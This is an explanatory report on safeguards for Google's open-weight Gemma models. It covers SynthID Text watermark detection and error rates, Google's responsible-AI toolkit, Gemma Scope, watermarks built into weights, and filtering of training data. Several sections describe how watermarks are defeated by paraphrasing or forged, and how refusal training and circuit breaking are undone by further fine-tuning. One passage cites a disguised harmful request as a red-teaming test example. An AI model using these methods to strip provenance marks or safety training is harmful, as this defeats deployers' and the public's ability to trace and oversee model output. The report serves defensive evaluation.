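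Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, generated five marked texts with the same Gemma 2 9B model and had GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each one. They used a threshold of 0.52. Four of the five originals reached it, one of them exactly, and none of the ten altered versions did. The originals averaged 0.520, the paraphrases 0.502 and the summaries 0.505, so little of the signal was left. Five texts are too few for a reliable rate, but the result points the same way as larger tests. (Meta's watermarks for images and video did much better in the same study: 19 of 20 altered items were still detectable.)

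Tamim and Khan cite a larger benchmark, WaterPark, which Liang and colleagues published in 2025. In that benchmark, SynthID Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% on untouched text to 49.8% after moderate rewording and 23.2% after translation. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought the detection rates of all ten watermarks tested below 30%.

Even long texts can escape detection after paraphrasing. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) tested texts averaging about 1,000 tokens, using a threshold that wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,000. More than 90% of attempts with an ordinary paraphrasing model produced a faithful rewording that the detector missed, compared with 2% and 26% for two older watermarks. The researchers attribute most of the difference to SynthID Text's relatively long window of four preceding tokens.

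Newer watermarks have not solved the problem of paraphrasing. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six schemes, not including SynthID Text, and found that none could be reliably detected after a language model paraphrased the text. The paper's own scheme detected 99.4% of untouched 200-token texts. After paraphrasing, it detected fewer than 10%, even with a much more lenient threshold.

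A better detector may catch some of the reworded texts that a standard one misses. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that a standard statistical test found 42% of watermarked texts after one rewording, while its own detector found 84%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. After eight rewordings, the rates were 24% and 64%. These figures are for watermark detection in general and don't show how well Google's detectors would perform.

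Marked text can also be hard to detect when it is a small part of a longer document. Suppose that 400 marked tokens average 0.53, which is 6.6 standard deviations above chance. If they are in a 4,000-token document and the rest is human-written, the average falls to 0.503, only 2.1 standard deviations above chance. Sander and colleagues found that detectors scoring a whole document could no longer detect 400 marked tokens at about this point. Their own detector, which searches for marked passages separately, still found them in a document of 12,000 tokens.

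### Why unmarked text gets flagged

In theory, the detector's false positive rate depends only on the threshold and the number of g-values. A fixed threshold therefore produces false positives more often on short texts than on long ones, and Google DeepMind advises deployers who use the weighted mean score to calculate thresholds for specific text lengths.

The forensic study's threshold of 0.53, with 30 layers and 50 tokens, should wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts, or slightly more with the weighted score. That would be about two of the 184 human texts, but the detector flagged ten. Rewording unmarked text with a model that doesn't use the watermark shouldn't raise the false positive rate, because the new words are unrelated to the key. This is an advantage over detectors that judge writing style. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that paraphrasing human text raised one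 such detector's false positive rate from 1% to 20%, although others hardly changed.

The human texts are a likelier explanation. If several of the 184 were versions of the same original, they would share phrases and therefore g-values, and one phrase with high g-values by chance could cause several flags. Some texts may also have been shorter than 50 tokens. One flagged text, a standard typing-test sentence, scored 0.566. In a sentence of only twelve tokens, the average varies so much that about one unmarked text in eight would exceed 0.53.

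Larger experiments suggest that a well-designed statistical test can keep false flags close to the intended rate. Sander and colleagues checked a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, and the rate of false flags followed the theory down to about one in 10,000. But the theory doesn't hold for every watermark. Luan and colleagues set three detectors to flag one unmarked text in 100,000 and ran them on a million texts. Each detector should have produced ten false flags, but the actual counts were 6, 10 and 136.

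A text can also test positive because someone has forged the watermark. Jovanović and colleagues tried to imitate SynthID Text without the key, and 4% of their attempts were well written and fooled the detector. With more effort they reached 15%, compared with over 80% for two rival watermarks. Most of the forgeries also left statistical traces that a separate test could find in a large enough sample. Forgery is therefore difficult, but a deployer can't rule it out when someone has a motive to pass off harmful text as the deployer's.

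### The dispute over the Bayesian detector

Researchers disagree about whether to use SynthID Text's Bayesian detector, which needs training, or one of the mean scores. Sander and colleagues avoid the Bayesian detector for four reasons:

- It gives no guaranteed false positive rate. Its output is an estimated probability, and no formula converts that into, say, one wrong flag in 10,000.
- Its error rate depends on the training data. The researchers found that it became much less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, and they expect a deployer to need a new detector after changing the model, language or sampling settings.
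- It doesn't suit a search for marked passages in a long document. Checking 1,000 passages with a total false positive rate of 1% requires a rate of about one in 100,000 for each, which a learned score can't guarantee.
- Outsiders can't easily audit a trained classifier, which is a weakness in a legal dispute.

They add that the detector is not open source and that they could not reproduce its published results. The first claim seems to conflict with the release, because Hugging Face describes a Bayesian detector class in its Transformers library and an example of how to train it. They may mean the detector Google trained for Gemini, which it has not released.

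The argument for the Bayesian detector is that it finds more watermarked text. Dathathri and colleagues report better results with it and used it for most of their experiments. Omidi and colleagues give a theoretical reason by proving that adding layers eventually weakens detection with the mean score but never with the Bayesian score. The Bayesian score does take more computation.

It also makes forgery harder, cutting the success rate of the stronger forgeries from 15% to 5% in tests by Jovanović and colleagues. They explain that the detector learns to recognise the deployer's model as well as the watermark, and a forger usually writes with a different model.

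Dathathri and colleagues scored human answers to 10,000 questions and set the threshold at the score that the top 1% exceeded, rather than relying on a formula for the false positive rate. This method is sound if the texts being checked resemble those answers. It also corrects for the detector's assumption about how common watermarked texts are, since changing that assumption shifts all the scores without changing their order. But 10,000 texts are too few to set a much stricter threshold, because at a false positive rate of one in 10,000 the threshold would depend on a single text.

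The SynthID Text detector can be set to abstain when it is unsure. It can then detect 95% of the watermarked texts it judges, with a false positive rate of 1%, but some texts get no verdict.

A deployer with plenty of text from its own product has good reason to choose the Bayesian detector, and can measure the detector's errors on that text. A mean score with a threshold set for the document's length is easier to defend when the document's origin is unknown or the person accused is entitled to check the calculation.

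### What a detection means when marked texts are rare

Suppose someone checks 1,000 texts, 100 of them watermarked, using a detector with the error rates from the forensic study. It correctly flags 20 of the watermarked texts (20%) and wrongly flags about 49 of the 900 unmarked texts (5.4%). Only 20 of the 69 flags, or 29%, are correct.

The 5.4% comes from reworded human text, so the rate for ordinary human writing could be different. The study's 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 9.7%, which would mean between 27 and 87 wrong flags.

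The table compares this with better conditions. The second and third rows use the 85% detection rate at 400 tokens. The last row uses Chen and colleagues' result from the previous section, about 88% at 250 tokens with a much stricter threshold.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Marked texts in 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
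| 20% | 5.4% | 100 | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 85% | 1% | 100 | 85 | 9 | 90% |
| 85% | 1% | 10 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 46% |
| 88% | 0.01% | 10 | 8.8 | 0.1 | 99% |

A strict threshold makes detections trustworthy even when few texts are watermarked, provided the texts are long and unedited and the actual false positive rate matches the intended one.

### Counting, tracing and accusing

The evidence supports using the watermark to estimate how much marked text a large collection contains. Individual errors matter less here, because the person counting can correct for them. If *q* is the share of texts flagged, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of marked texts is

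b = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the second row of the table, the detector flags 9.4% of the texts, and the formula gives (0.094 − 0.01) / (0.85 − 0.01) = 10%, the true share. If the real false positive rate were 2%, the estimate would be 8.9%, which is still useful. The forensic study's rates also give 10%, but that estimate is much less reliable, because if the true false positive rate were 3%, the estimate from the same number of flags would be 23%. Both estimates leave out machine-written text that never had this watermark, and both will be too low if people have edited many of the marked texts.

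A deployer can also trace its own output, for example to keep text from its chatbot out of the data for its next model. The deployer holds the key, knows the model and sampling settings, and can measure both error rates on its own text. It can skip short texts, and if it flags a text wrongly, it loses only a usable document. Luan and colleagues recommend a similar use, where an organisation checks its own records for AI-generated text, as long as the text is relatively intact.

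An accusation against an individual needs much stronger evidence. A teacher who checks 200 honest essays at a false positive rate of 1% has an 87% chance of flagging at least one. US federal courts ask whether a forensic method has a known error rate, and Tamim and Khan conclude that none of the three watermarks they tested has a stable error rate. Their small study can't establish this for long texts, but the other tests also show that error rates change with the text's length, the model and any editing.

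Even a correct detection doesn't show how someone used a chatbot. A student could hand in watermarked text after asking a chatbot to write the whole essay or only to polish the grammar in their own draft. A negative result doesn't rule out chatbot use either.

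## What else is in the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit?

In September 2025, the overview page of Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* listed fifteen entries, including ShieldGemma and SynthID Text. Six concern software that handles the prompts and answers of a product's real users. The other nine are written guidance and tools for finding faults before release. A deployer who uses the whole toolkit writes a policy, adjusts the model to follow it, tests the result, adds filters and publishes documentation.

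### Writing a policy

In its design guidance, Google advises developers building on Gemma to define what their application must not produce, and offers seven sample rules. Four cover hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content, in much the same words as ShieldGemma's policies. The other three forbid reciting private personal data, promoting harmful goods and services, and giving instructions for illegal or deceptive acts such as phishing.

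The pharmacy can't copy these sample policies as they are, because the rule on harmful goods mentions pharmaceuticals alongside gambling and fireworks. Google offers the samples only as illustrations, explaining that an app that suggests family activities might ban violence while one that summarises science fiction plots might allow it. Google also recommends spelling out exceptions with examples, because vague rules lead people to mislabel training data and disagree about which answers pass. The pharmacy still has to decide where advice about a drug becomes dangerous content.

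### Adjusting the model

A deployer can change a model's behaviour by tuning, which is further training, or with a prompt template, which is text the software wraps around each user's message. Google warns that a template usually gives weaker control than tuning and is easier for a hostile user to defeat.

For tuning, the toolkit supplies explanations, a tutorial and a few sample records. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from risky requests paired with safe answers. In one sample, the request is for a program that would text an advert for fentanyl to 250,000 phone numbers, and the answer is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, a second model learns which of two answers people prefer, and its scores guide the first model's training. A sample for this method contains a request for a program that gives the lethal dose of any ingredient, along with two answers,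 of which the refusal is marked as better.

A pharmacy may want a more useful answer than that, since its customers need to know which doses are dangerous. It then has to write its own tuning examples, covering every policy in every use of the product. Too much tuning can also damage the model's other abilities. If further safety tuning works badly, Google suggests using filters instead.

The toolkit also includes Model Alignment, a Python library that rewrites prompt templates without changing the model's weights. If the pharmacy's chatbot keeps answering questions about doses without asking the patient's age, a tester can write that complaint in plain language. The library sends the complaint, the prompt and the answer to a language model, which drafts a new template. Google also describes a slower workflow, in which the language model first turns complaints or corrected answers into guidelines,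 which the pharmacy can check and publish, and then rewrites the template to follow them.

Google's demonstration uses Gemini to improve prompts for Gemma 2. Mullins offers the library for use with "your preferred LLM", so a deployer who chose an open model to keep customers' messages off outside servers could rewrite prompts with a local model instead. Either way, the new template needs testing on examples that weren't used to write it.

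### Finding the faulty line in a prompt

The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, helps a deployer find out which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. The user selects part of the answer, and LIT calculates gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output there is to small changes in the numbers that represent each earlier token. LIT turns the gradients into a score for each token, adds up the scores by word, sentence or paragraph, and colours the text to show which parts had the most influence.

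PAIR's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* uses a restaurant recommender to demonstrate the method. The prompt contains three worked examples, followed by a description of a customer who likes cheese and can't eat eggs. When asked about quiche Lorraine, Gemma notes that it contains eggs but says it is "worth trying". The colours show that the onion soup example had the most influence of the three. That example recommends the soup to someone who dislikes onions. Once the developer corrects it, Gemma gives the right recommendation.

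The colours looked much the same after the correction, so the developer could learn from them where to look but not what was wrong. In another exercise, Gemma had to subtract 105 from 1,000 and got 995. Removing some distracting annotations from the prompt focused the colours on the right numbers, but the answer was still wrong.

LIT is more useful with an open-weights model than with a hosted one. Mullins notes that LIT can only generate text when connected to Gemini, but it can also calculate influence scores for models that deployers run themselves.

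### Testing the model and comparing versions

Google's testing guide follows the company's own practice with Gemini. It describes tests during development, formal tests by a separate group, attacks by specialist teams (red teaming) and tests by outside experts. A small company may have nobody to do the last three.

The guide also lists eleven public datasets. Five measure stereotypes, five concern toxic language or hate speech, and one measures truthfulness. None is about weapons or drugs, though the guide links separately to safety benchmarks from the engineering consortium MLCommons. Google warns that capable models can score close to 99% on public benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure progress. It says deployers should also build their own test sets, with both open requests and disguised ones, such as a question about explosives from someone who claims to be a cave explorer.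 The pharmacy would have to write similar test requests for its own chatbot.

LLM Comparator helps a deployer choose between two models, or between two prompts for the same model. A third language model judges pairs of answers, and the tool displays the results. Kahng, Wexler and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Comparator*, explain the scoring. "A is much better" counts as 1.5, "A is better" as 1.0 and "B is much better" as −1.5. The judge rates each pair several times, and A wins if its average is above 0.3. If four ratings say that A is better and two say that B is much better, the average is

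(4 × 1.0 − 2 × 1.5) / 6 = 0.17

which counts as a tie.

The tool breaks the results down by type of prompt and groups the judge's reasons into themes. It can also count phrases. In a study of six Google employees, one searched for "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately" to find answers where the model had refused a task. The pharmacy could do the same to check whether a stricter prompt makes its chatbot refuse ordinary questions about medicines.

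Another participant read individual answers closely because the judge is not always right. Kahng and colleagues add that the grouping of reasons also relies on a language model and can contain errors. They studied how people used the tool but did not measure whether it helped them make better decisions.

### Building a filter from a small set of examples

Google recommends classifiers for all of a product's policies, but ShieldGemma's four published policies match only four of the seven sample rules. For the other three, a deployer can try an "agile classifier", a language model adapted to a new policy with a small set of labelled examples.

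Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, introduced the method before Gemma existed. It works as follows:

1. People label some examples under the policy. In the experiments, half of the training examples were violations.
2. The software puts a "soft prompt" in front of each example. This is usually a set of ten adjustable vectors, or lists of numbers, which take the place of tokens but need not match any real words.
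3. The model calculates the probabilities of the possible labels, such as "yes" and "no". Training adjusts the vectors to make the correct label more likely, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.
4. To check a new text, the software puts the finished vectors in front of it and reads the probabilities, much as ShieldGemma's software does.

For PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, each vector has 8,192 numbers, so training the ten vectors adjusts only 81,920 numbers. One copy of the model can serve many policies because each policy needs only its own vectors.

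The table gives F1 scores for detecting offensive messages. It compares the 11-billion-parameter T5 XXL with the much smaller BERT, which earlier researchers had trained on 24,000 examples.

| Test | BERT, 24,000 examples | PaLM, 80 | PaLM, 2,000 | T5, 80 | T5, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Messages written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
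| Conversations | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

With 80 examples, PaLM roughly matched or beat BERT on all three tests, while T5 classified so many messages as harmless that it was useless. The researchers used another 500 labelled examples to choose the best version of each soft prompt, so the figure of 80 understates how much labelled data they used.

Results were more mixed on newspaper comments, which the researchers tested for seven traits such as sarcasm and hostility. With 80 examples, PaLM beat BERT on three traits, tied on one and did worse on three. With 2,000, it beat BERT on all seven.

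Google never published PaLM's weights, so its tutorial for deployers uses Gemma and a different training method, LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. For a 2,000 by 2,000 grid of weights, LoRA might train a 2,000 by 4 grid and a 4 by 2,000 grid, whose product has the same shape as the original. This requires training 16,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

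Google's *Agile Classifiers* reports an F1 of 0.80 after training on 200 examples from ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments labelled for hate speech. With 800 examples, F1 rose to 0.84. ROC-AUC, the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random harmless comment, rose more, from 0.78 to 0.88, so the extra labels helped more than the F1 scores suggest.

One person could label a few hundred examples for the pharmacy's rule on personal data. But Mozes and colleagues warn that a dataset written by one person may give the classifier more unintended biases, although a small dataset is easier to review. As with ShieldGemma, the pharmacy would also need labelled examples from its own traffic to measure the filter's errors.

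### Running the filters and informing users

The toolkit also lists three filtering services that run on Google's servers. Perspective API scores comments for toxicity, a Google Cloud service moderates text, and Checks AI Safety compares text with a deployer's policies. Deployers who use these services don't have to run a classifier themselves, but they do have to send users' messages to Google.

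A filter can leave the user with no answer, so Google advises preparing a standard reply for blocked messages. The deployer also has to choose thresholds and review wrongly blocked messages. For security, Google recommends its Secure AI Framework but calls the measures it covers "only the starting blocks". It says deployers will probably need further monitoring and alerts. The pharmacy would have to provide its own staff for that work.

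The toolkit links to model card templates for documentation. It also recommends telling users they are using experimental AI, giving them a way to report problems and letting them delete their stored activity. The pharmacy has to fill in the model card and respond to the reports itself.

### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind publishes Gemma Scope separately from the toolkit, for researchers who study what happens inside Gemma. At each layer, the model represents a token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These are hard to interpret because a single number can help represent many unrelated ideas. Gemma Scope contains sparse autoencoders, small networks that convert this list into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero for any one token. Training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing the original numbers closely from few features.

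Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name what they have in common, such as flattery or computer code. They can also change the feature and see whether the model's answer changes. The first Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3. Both include transcoders, which help researchers trace how features in one layer affect later ones. The first release had transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the second has them across the Gemma 3 models.

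The autoencoders are useful for investigating why a model flatters users or refuses a request, but they don't classify a customer's message for the pharmacy. To build a filter from their features, the pharmacy would have to find the relevant ones and measure the filter's errors, as with any other classifier. The autoencoders are also specific to particular models, so a deployer who tunes Gemma would need to check that they still work, and one who moves to a different model would need new ones.

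### Which parts Google still maintains

Google has let several of the toolkit's smaller components age, and one of its filtering services is about to close.

| Component | Used on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agile classifiers | Live traffic, once trained | Tutorial online in July 2026, using an early 2B Gemma |
| Perspective API | Live traffic | Closes on 31 December 2026 |
| Text moderation service | Live traffic | On the toolkit's list in September 2025 |
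| Checks Guardrails API | Live traffic | Early version, access on request in June 2026 |
| LIT | Prompts in development | Not archived, but latest release dates from December 2024 |
| LLM Comparator | Test results | Archived in February 2026 |
| Model Alignment | Prompt templates | No archive notice in April 2026 |

PAIR archived the code for LLM Comparator on 12 February 2026, according to the notice on PAIR's *LLM Comparator* repository. Developers can still copy and run the code, but PAIR no longer accepts changes to the repository. In June, Google still recommended the tool on its *LLM Comparator* page without mentioning that the code had been archived.

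The status of PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* is less clear. In March 2026, its page described it as "under active development by a small team", but the newest version in a July copy of the package index, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), was by then 19 months old. The repository for PAIR's *Model Alignment* showed only four recorded changes in total. Google has built a version of Model Alignment into Vertex AI Studio, its cloud service for developing prompts.

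The end of Perspective API is more disruptive, because products that depend on it will lose their filter. Deployers who have downloaded ShieldGemma don't face this risk. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, cites lower demand for a standalone tool in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* and offers no direct help with moving to another one. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) discusses what the closure means for researchers who used the service for measurement.

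Google has newer filters for live traffic. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers for applications on Google's cloud or another provider's. Model Armor was not on the toolkit's September 2025 list.

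## Which safeguards can be made to stay with open weights?

A safeguard stays with a downloaded model only if it is part of the model's weights, and ShieldGemma and SynthID Text are not. Researchers have built other watermarks into the weights, and the newest ones partly survive the further training that users often give a model. For dangerous knowledge, the most durable method tested so far is to remove the material from the training data.

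### Why ShieldGemma and SynthID Text are optional

ShieldGemma is a separate model and SynthID Text is a setting in the code that samples tokens, so Gemma's weights work the same without them. A deployer may leave the watermark out without meaning to. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that the software people use to run open models may not turn on a watermark by default, or may not support one at all. Users can also switch it off. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) makes this objection to all watermarks that act on sampling, citing SynthID Text as an example.

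Gemma's refusals stay with the model because Google trained them into the weights. A copy on a laptop with no internet connection will still refuse many harmful requests. But anyone can train that copy further, often for ordinary reasons. A pharmacy, for example, might tune Gemma on its customers' questions, and a safeguard in the weights would then be useful only if it survived the tuning.

### Training a model to imitate a watermark

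Gu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can learn to write watermarked text by itself. They ran one copy of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, with watermarking software and trained a second copy to give the same next-token probabilities. In another version of the experiment, the first copy wrote 640,000 watermarked texts and the second trained on those. After training, the second copy produced the watermark with ordinary sampling software.

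One of the watermarks they tested uses a "green list". The software combines a key with the preceding token to pick a quarter of the vocabulary, and adds 2 to the score of every token on that list. This makes each green token about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others. If the green tokens had a total probability of 25% before, they now have

(0.25 × 7.4) / (0.25 × 7.4 + 0.75) = 71%

The detector counts green tokens and checks whether there are more than chance would explain.

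The student learned this watermark well. In its typical 200-token text, the signal was so strong that only about 7 unmarked texts in a billion would match it. But when the list depended on two preceding tokens instead of one, about one unmarked text in ten would match. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the student had to learn 32,000 lists with one preceding token and about a billion with two. Training five times longer reduced the share of unmarked texts that would match to about one in 80.

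Gu and colleagues also tried a watermark that used the four preceding tokens, as SynthID Text usually does. The student's text was hard to tell from unmarked text. They did not test SynthID Text, but the result suggests that Google would struggle to train its own watermark into Gemma this way.

A learned watermark has one advantage over SynthID Text, whose signal weakens at low temperatures. The student model's green-list watermark became easier to detect as the temperature fell, and was strongest when the software always chose the most likely token.

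But the learned watermark disappeared when Gu and colleagues trained the student further on ordinary web text. As few as 500 steps were enough, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. A modest tuning project can easily take that many. Three passes through 5,000 examples in batches of 16 would take the pharmacy about 940 steps.

### Adding a watermark to a tuned model

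Distillation also works badly on models already tuned for a task. In *WAPITI*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied it to a version of Llama 2 tuned for mathematics. The model's score on school maths problems fell almost to zero, and the watermark was barely detectable.

Their alternative is to train the watermark into the base model once, record how much each weight changed, and add those changes to the tuned model:

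marked tuned weights = tuned weights + λ × (marked base weights − base weights)

The number λ sets the strength of the watermark. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the marked base model and 0.60 in the maths model, then with λ = 1 it is 0.63 in the marked maths model. The method works because the watermark and maths changes point in nearly unrelated directions, so adding one set hardly disturbs the other.

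The marked maths model did about as well on maths as it had before it was marked. With a green-list watermark, a random marked text scored higher than a random human text 92% of the time, compared with 96% when software added the watermark during sampling. The method worked less well on the chat version of Pythia, a smaller model, where the figure was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Further training also weakened this watermark, with a clear decline after 400 steps, and the model's maths skill declined with it. Chen, Qiu and colleagues count this as a defence, because a user who removes the watermark also loses the skill. But this deters only people who need the skill, and a deployer who tunes the model for an innocent purpose could lose both by accident.

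### OpenStamp and WoE

Two methods from 2026 put the watermark in a small part of the model. OpenStamp changes only the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token. Bakshi and colleagues add offsets to this layer that have three effects:

1. They rearrange the internal numbers so that passages with similar meanings end up close together.
2. They use the result to choose from a fixed set of green lists, or to blend several of them.
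3. They raise the scores of the tokens on the chosen lists.

A paraphrase has much the same meaning as the original, so it tends to lead to the same lists. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 91% of paraphrased texts from Llama 2 and 79% of those from a Mistral model. For the distilled watermark, the rate was about 60% on both models.

To check a text, the developer runs it through the marked model and the original. The detector divides each token's probability under the marked model by its probability under the original, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the tokens are typically 1.2 times as probable under the marked model, the average is ln 1.2 = 0.18. The detector caught at least 99.9% of unedited, marked 200-token texts from Llama 2 at a false positive rate of 1%. The average for unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it, so no formula gives the false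 positive rate and the developer has to measure it on examples.

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes WoE (Watermarking of Experts), a watermark for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, many layers contain a set of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model's owner secretly selects three experts in the later layers and trains them to favour a secret quarter of the vocabulary. The watermark affects only the tokens that pass through those experts, so it disturbs the model less than a watermark that acts on every token.

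The detector runs the text through the owner's copy of the marked model to find the places where the three experts were active. It then compares the number of green tokens at those places with the number expected from the original model. If there are 100 such places and the original model gives green tokens a probability of 25% at each, the expected count is 25, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3. A text with 40 green tokens would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected count.

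Across eight models, WoE detected an average of 92.5% of watermarked 300-token texts, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of unwatermarked ones. At 100 tokens, it detected only about half. The watermark reduced quality somewhat, lowering benchmark accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average and raising perplexity by 14%. SynthID Text's non-distortionary mode does not reduce quality on average.

When te Lintelo and colleagues set WoE's threshold using only the original model's own text, the detector wrongly flagged 4.7% of human texts for one model. They therefore calibrated it on four kinds of innocent text, including human writing and other models' output, which reduced the average rate for human text to about 1%.

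### How much of a watermark survives later changes

Te Lintelo and colleagues developed WoE for stolen models, but the problem is the same for published models because somebody else controls the software. They trained two marked models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for another 1,000 steps on ordinary web text. The table shows the share of marked texts that the detector caught before and after this training, at a false positive rate of about 1%. GaussMark is an older method that adds random noise to some of the weights.

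| Watermark | OLMoE, before | OLMoE, after | DeepSeek, before | DeepSeek, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoE | 95.3% | 60.4% | 91.6% | 65.5% |
| GaussMark | 88.1% | 38.5% | 86.3% | 37.2% |
| Distilled green list | 90.1% | 17.2% | 85.8% | 18.6% |

Most of WoE's decline came in the first 500 steps, after which it levelled off. A detection rate of 60% is too low to find every marked text, but it is enough to show that a collection of texts probably came from a marked model. The distilled watermark might still be detectable in a large collection, though rarely in a single text.

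Many users also train a base model on instructions and answers to turn it into a chatbot. Bakshi and colleagues did this with watermarked versions of Llama 2, then tested two kinds of output. The "Unremovable" watermark always favours the same tokens.

| Watermark | Detected in news text | Detected in answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 69.9% |
| Unremovable | 96.5% | 70.7% |
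| GaussMark | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Distilled green list | 95.2% | 9.0% |

The right-hand column matters more to the pharmacy, which needs answers for customers rather than news stories. OpenStamp and Unremovable each miss roughly three answers in ten. The distilled watermark is almost useless for answers, though it does well on news. A watermark can therefore look more durable than it is if researchers test it only on text unlike the examples used for tuning.

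Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, does much less damage. People often quantise open models to fit them on smaller machines. OpenStamp's detection rate on news text was 100% after both 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation, at a false positive rate of 1%. WoE's rate fell by no more than 2.7 points at 8 bits, and to 89.5% and 86.4% at 4 bits.

Paraphrasing remains a serious weakness for WoE. After another model reworded the texts, WoE's detector caught 34.9% of those from OLMoE and 57.0% of those from DeepSeek. Keeping a watermark in the weights prevents a user from simply turning it off, but does not protect the watermark from later changes to the text.

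### A watermark for Gemma would have to start with a new model

Google has not announced a weight-embedded watermark for any Gemma model, and it can't usefully add OpenStamp to the ones it has already released. OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original weights private, because the watermark is the difference between the original and the marked model. Bakshi and colleagues state that the method is not applicable to models whose original weights are public. WoE also relies on keeping the original weights private. With any method, people could also keep using the unmarked copies they already have.

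Google could watermark the weights of a future Gemma model before release and keep the unmarked originals private. It would then hold the secret needed to detect the watermark, so it would have to run the detector or offer it as a service. With SynthID Text, each deployer has its own key and can check for its own text, whereas a watermark in the weights would identify text from Gemma whichever deployer produced it.

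### Refusals and training meant to resist change

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have the knowledge in its weights. Refusal training changes how the model responds, and further training can reverse that. Several research groups have tried to make such protections harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work and found that existing techniques consistently failed within several hundred steps of further training.

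Circuit breaking was one of the strongest techniques the researchers tested. It trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled on a harmful topic but unchanged on others. Before any further training, it suppressed dangerous biology knowledge about as well as removing the material from the training data. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. Ordinary tuning could therefore remove the protection without the deployer noticing, so it makes sense to repeat safety tests after any tuning.

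### Removing dangerous material before training

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested whether a model is harder to make dangerous if it never learns dangerous knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed documents related to biological threats from some models' training data.

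The filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of specialist words and kept the others, which made up more than 90% of the total. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents, to avoid removing harmless biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

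The researchers measured the effect of filtering with questions on topics such as virology and the history of bioweapons. These questions are a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and do not test whether someone could make a weapon. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

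The filtered models also kept this protection through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, more than ten times as much as the earlier techniques had withstood. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the protection is permanent.

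O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. They expected this to strengthen the protection but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. The false documents often improved the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using a fact that appears in the prompt. On a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when they were given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them do less well, but no combination of defences held up in every test. The researchers note that someone who can already find such a passage could read it without the model, so the model may add little help.

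The method also suits some harms better than others. A developer can try to leave out the specialist knowledge needed to give instructions for a weapon. Removing documents would probably do less to prevent the hate speech and harassment that ShieldGemma screens for, because a model can write an insult or a threat without rare facts.

### The example of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used data removal on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot launched it in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company says it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

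Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking skill to security material in the general data for a late stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, on a test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

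| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
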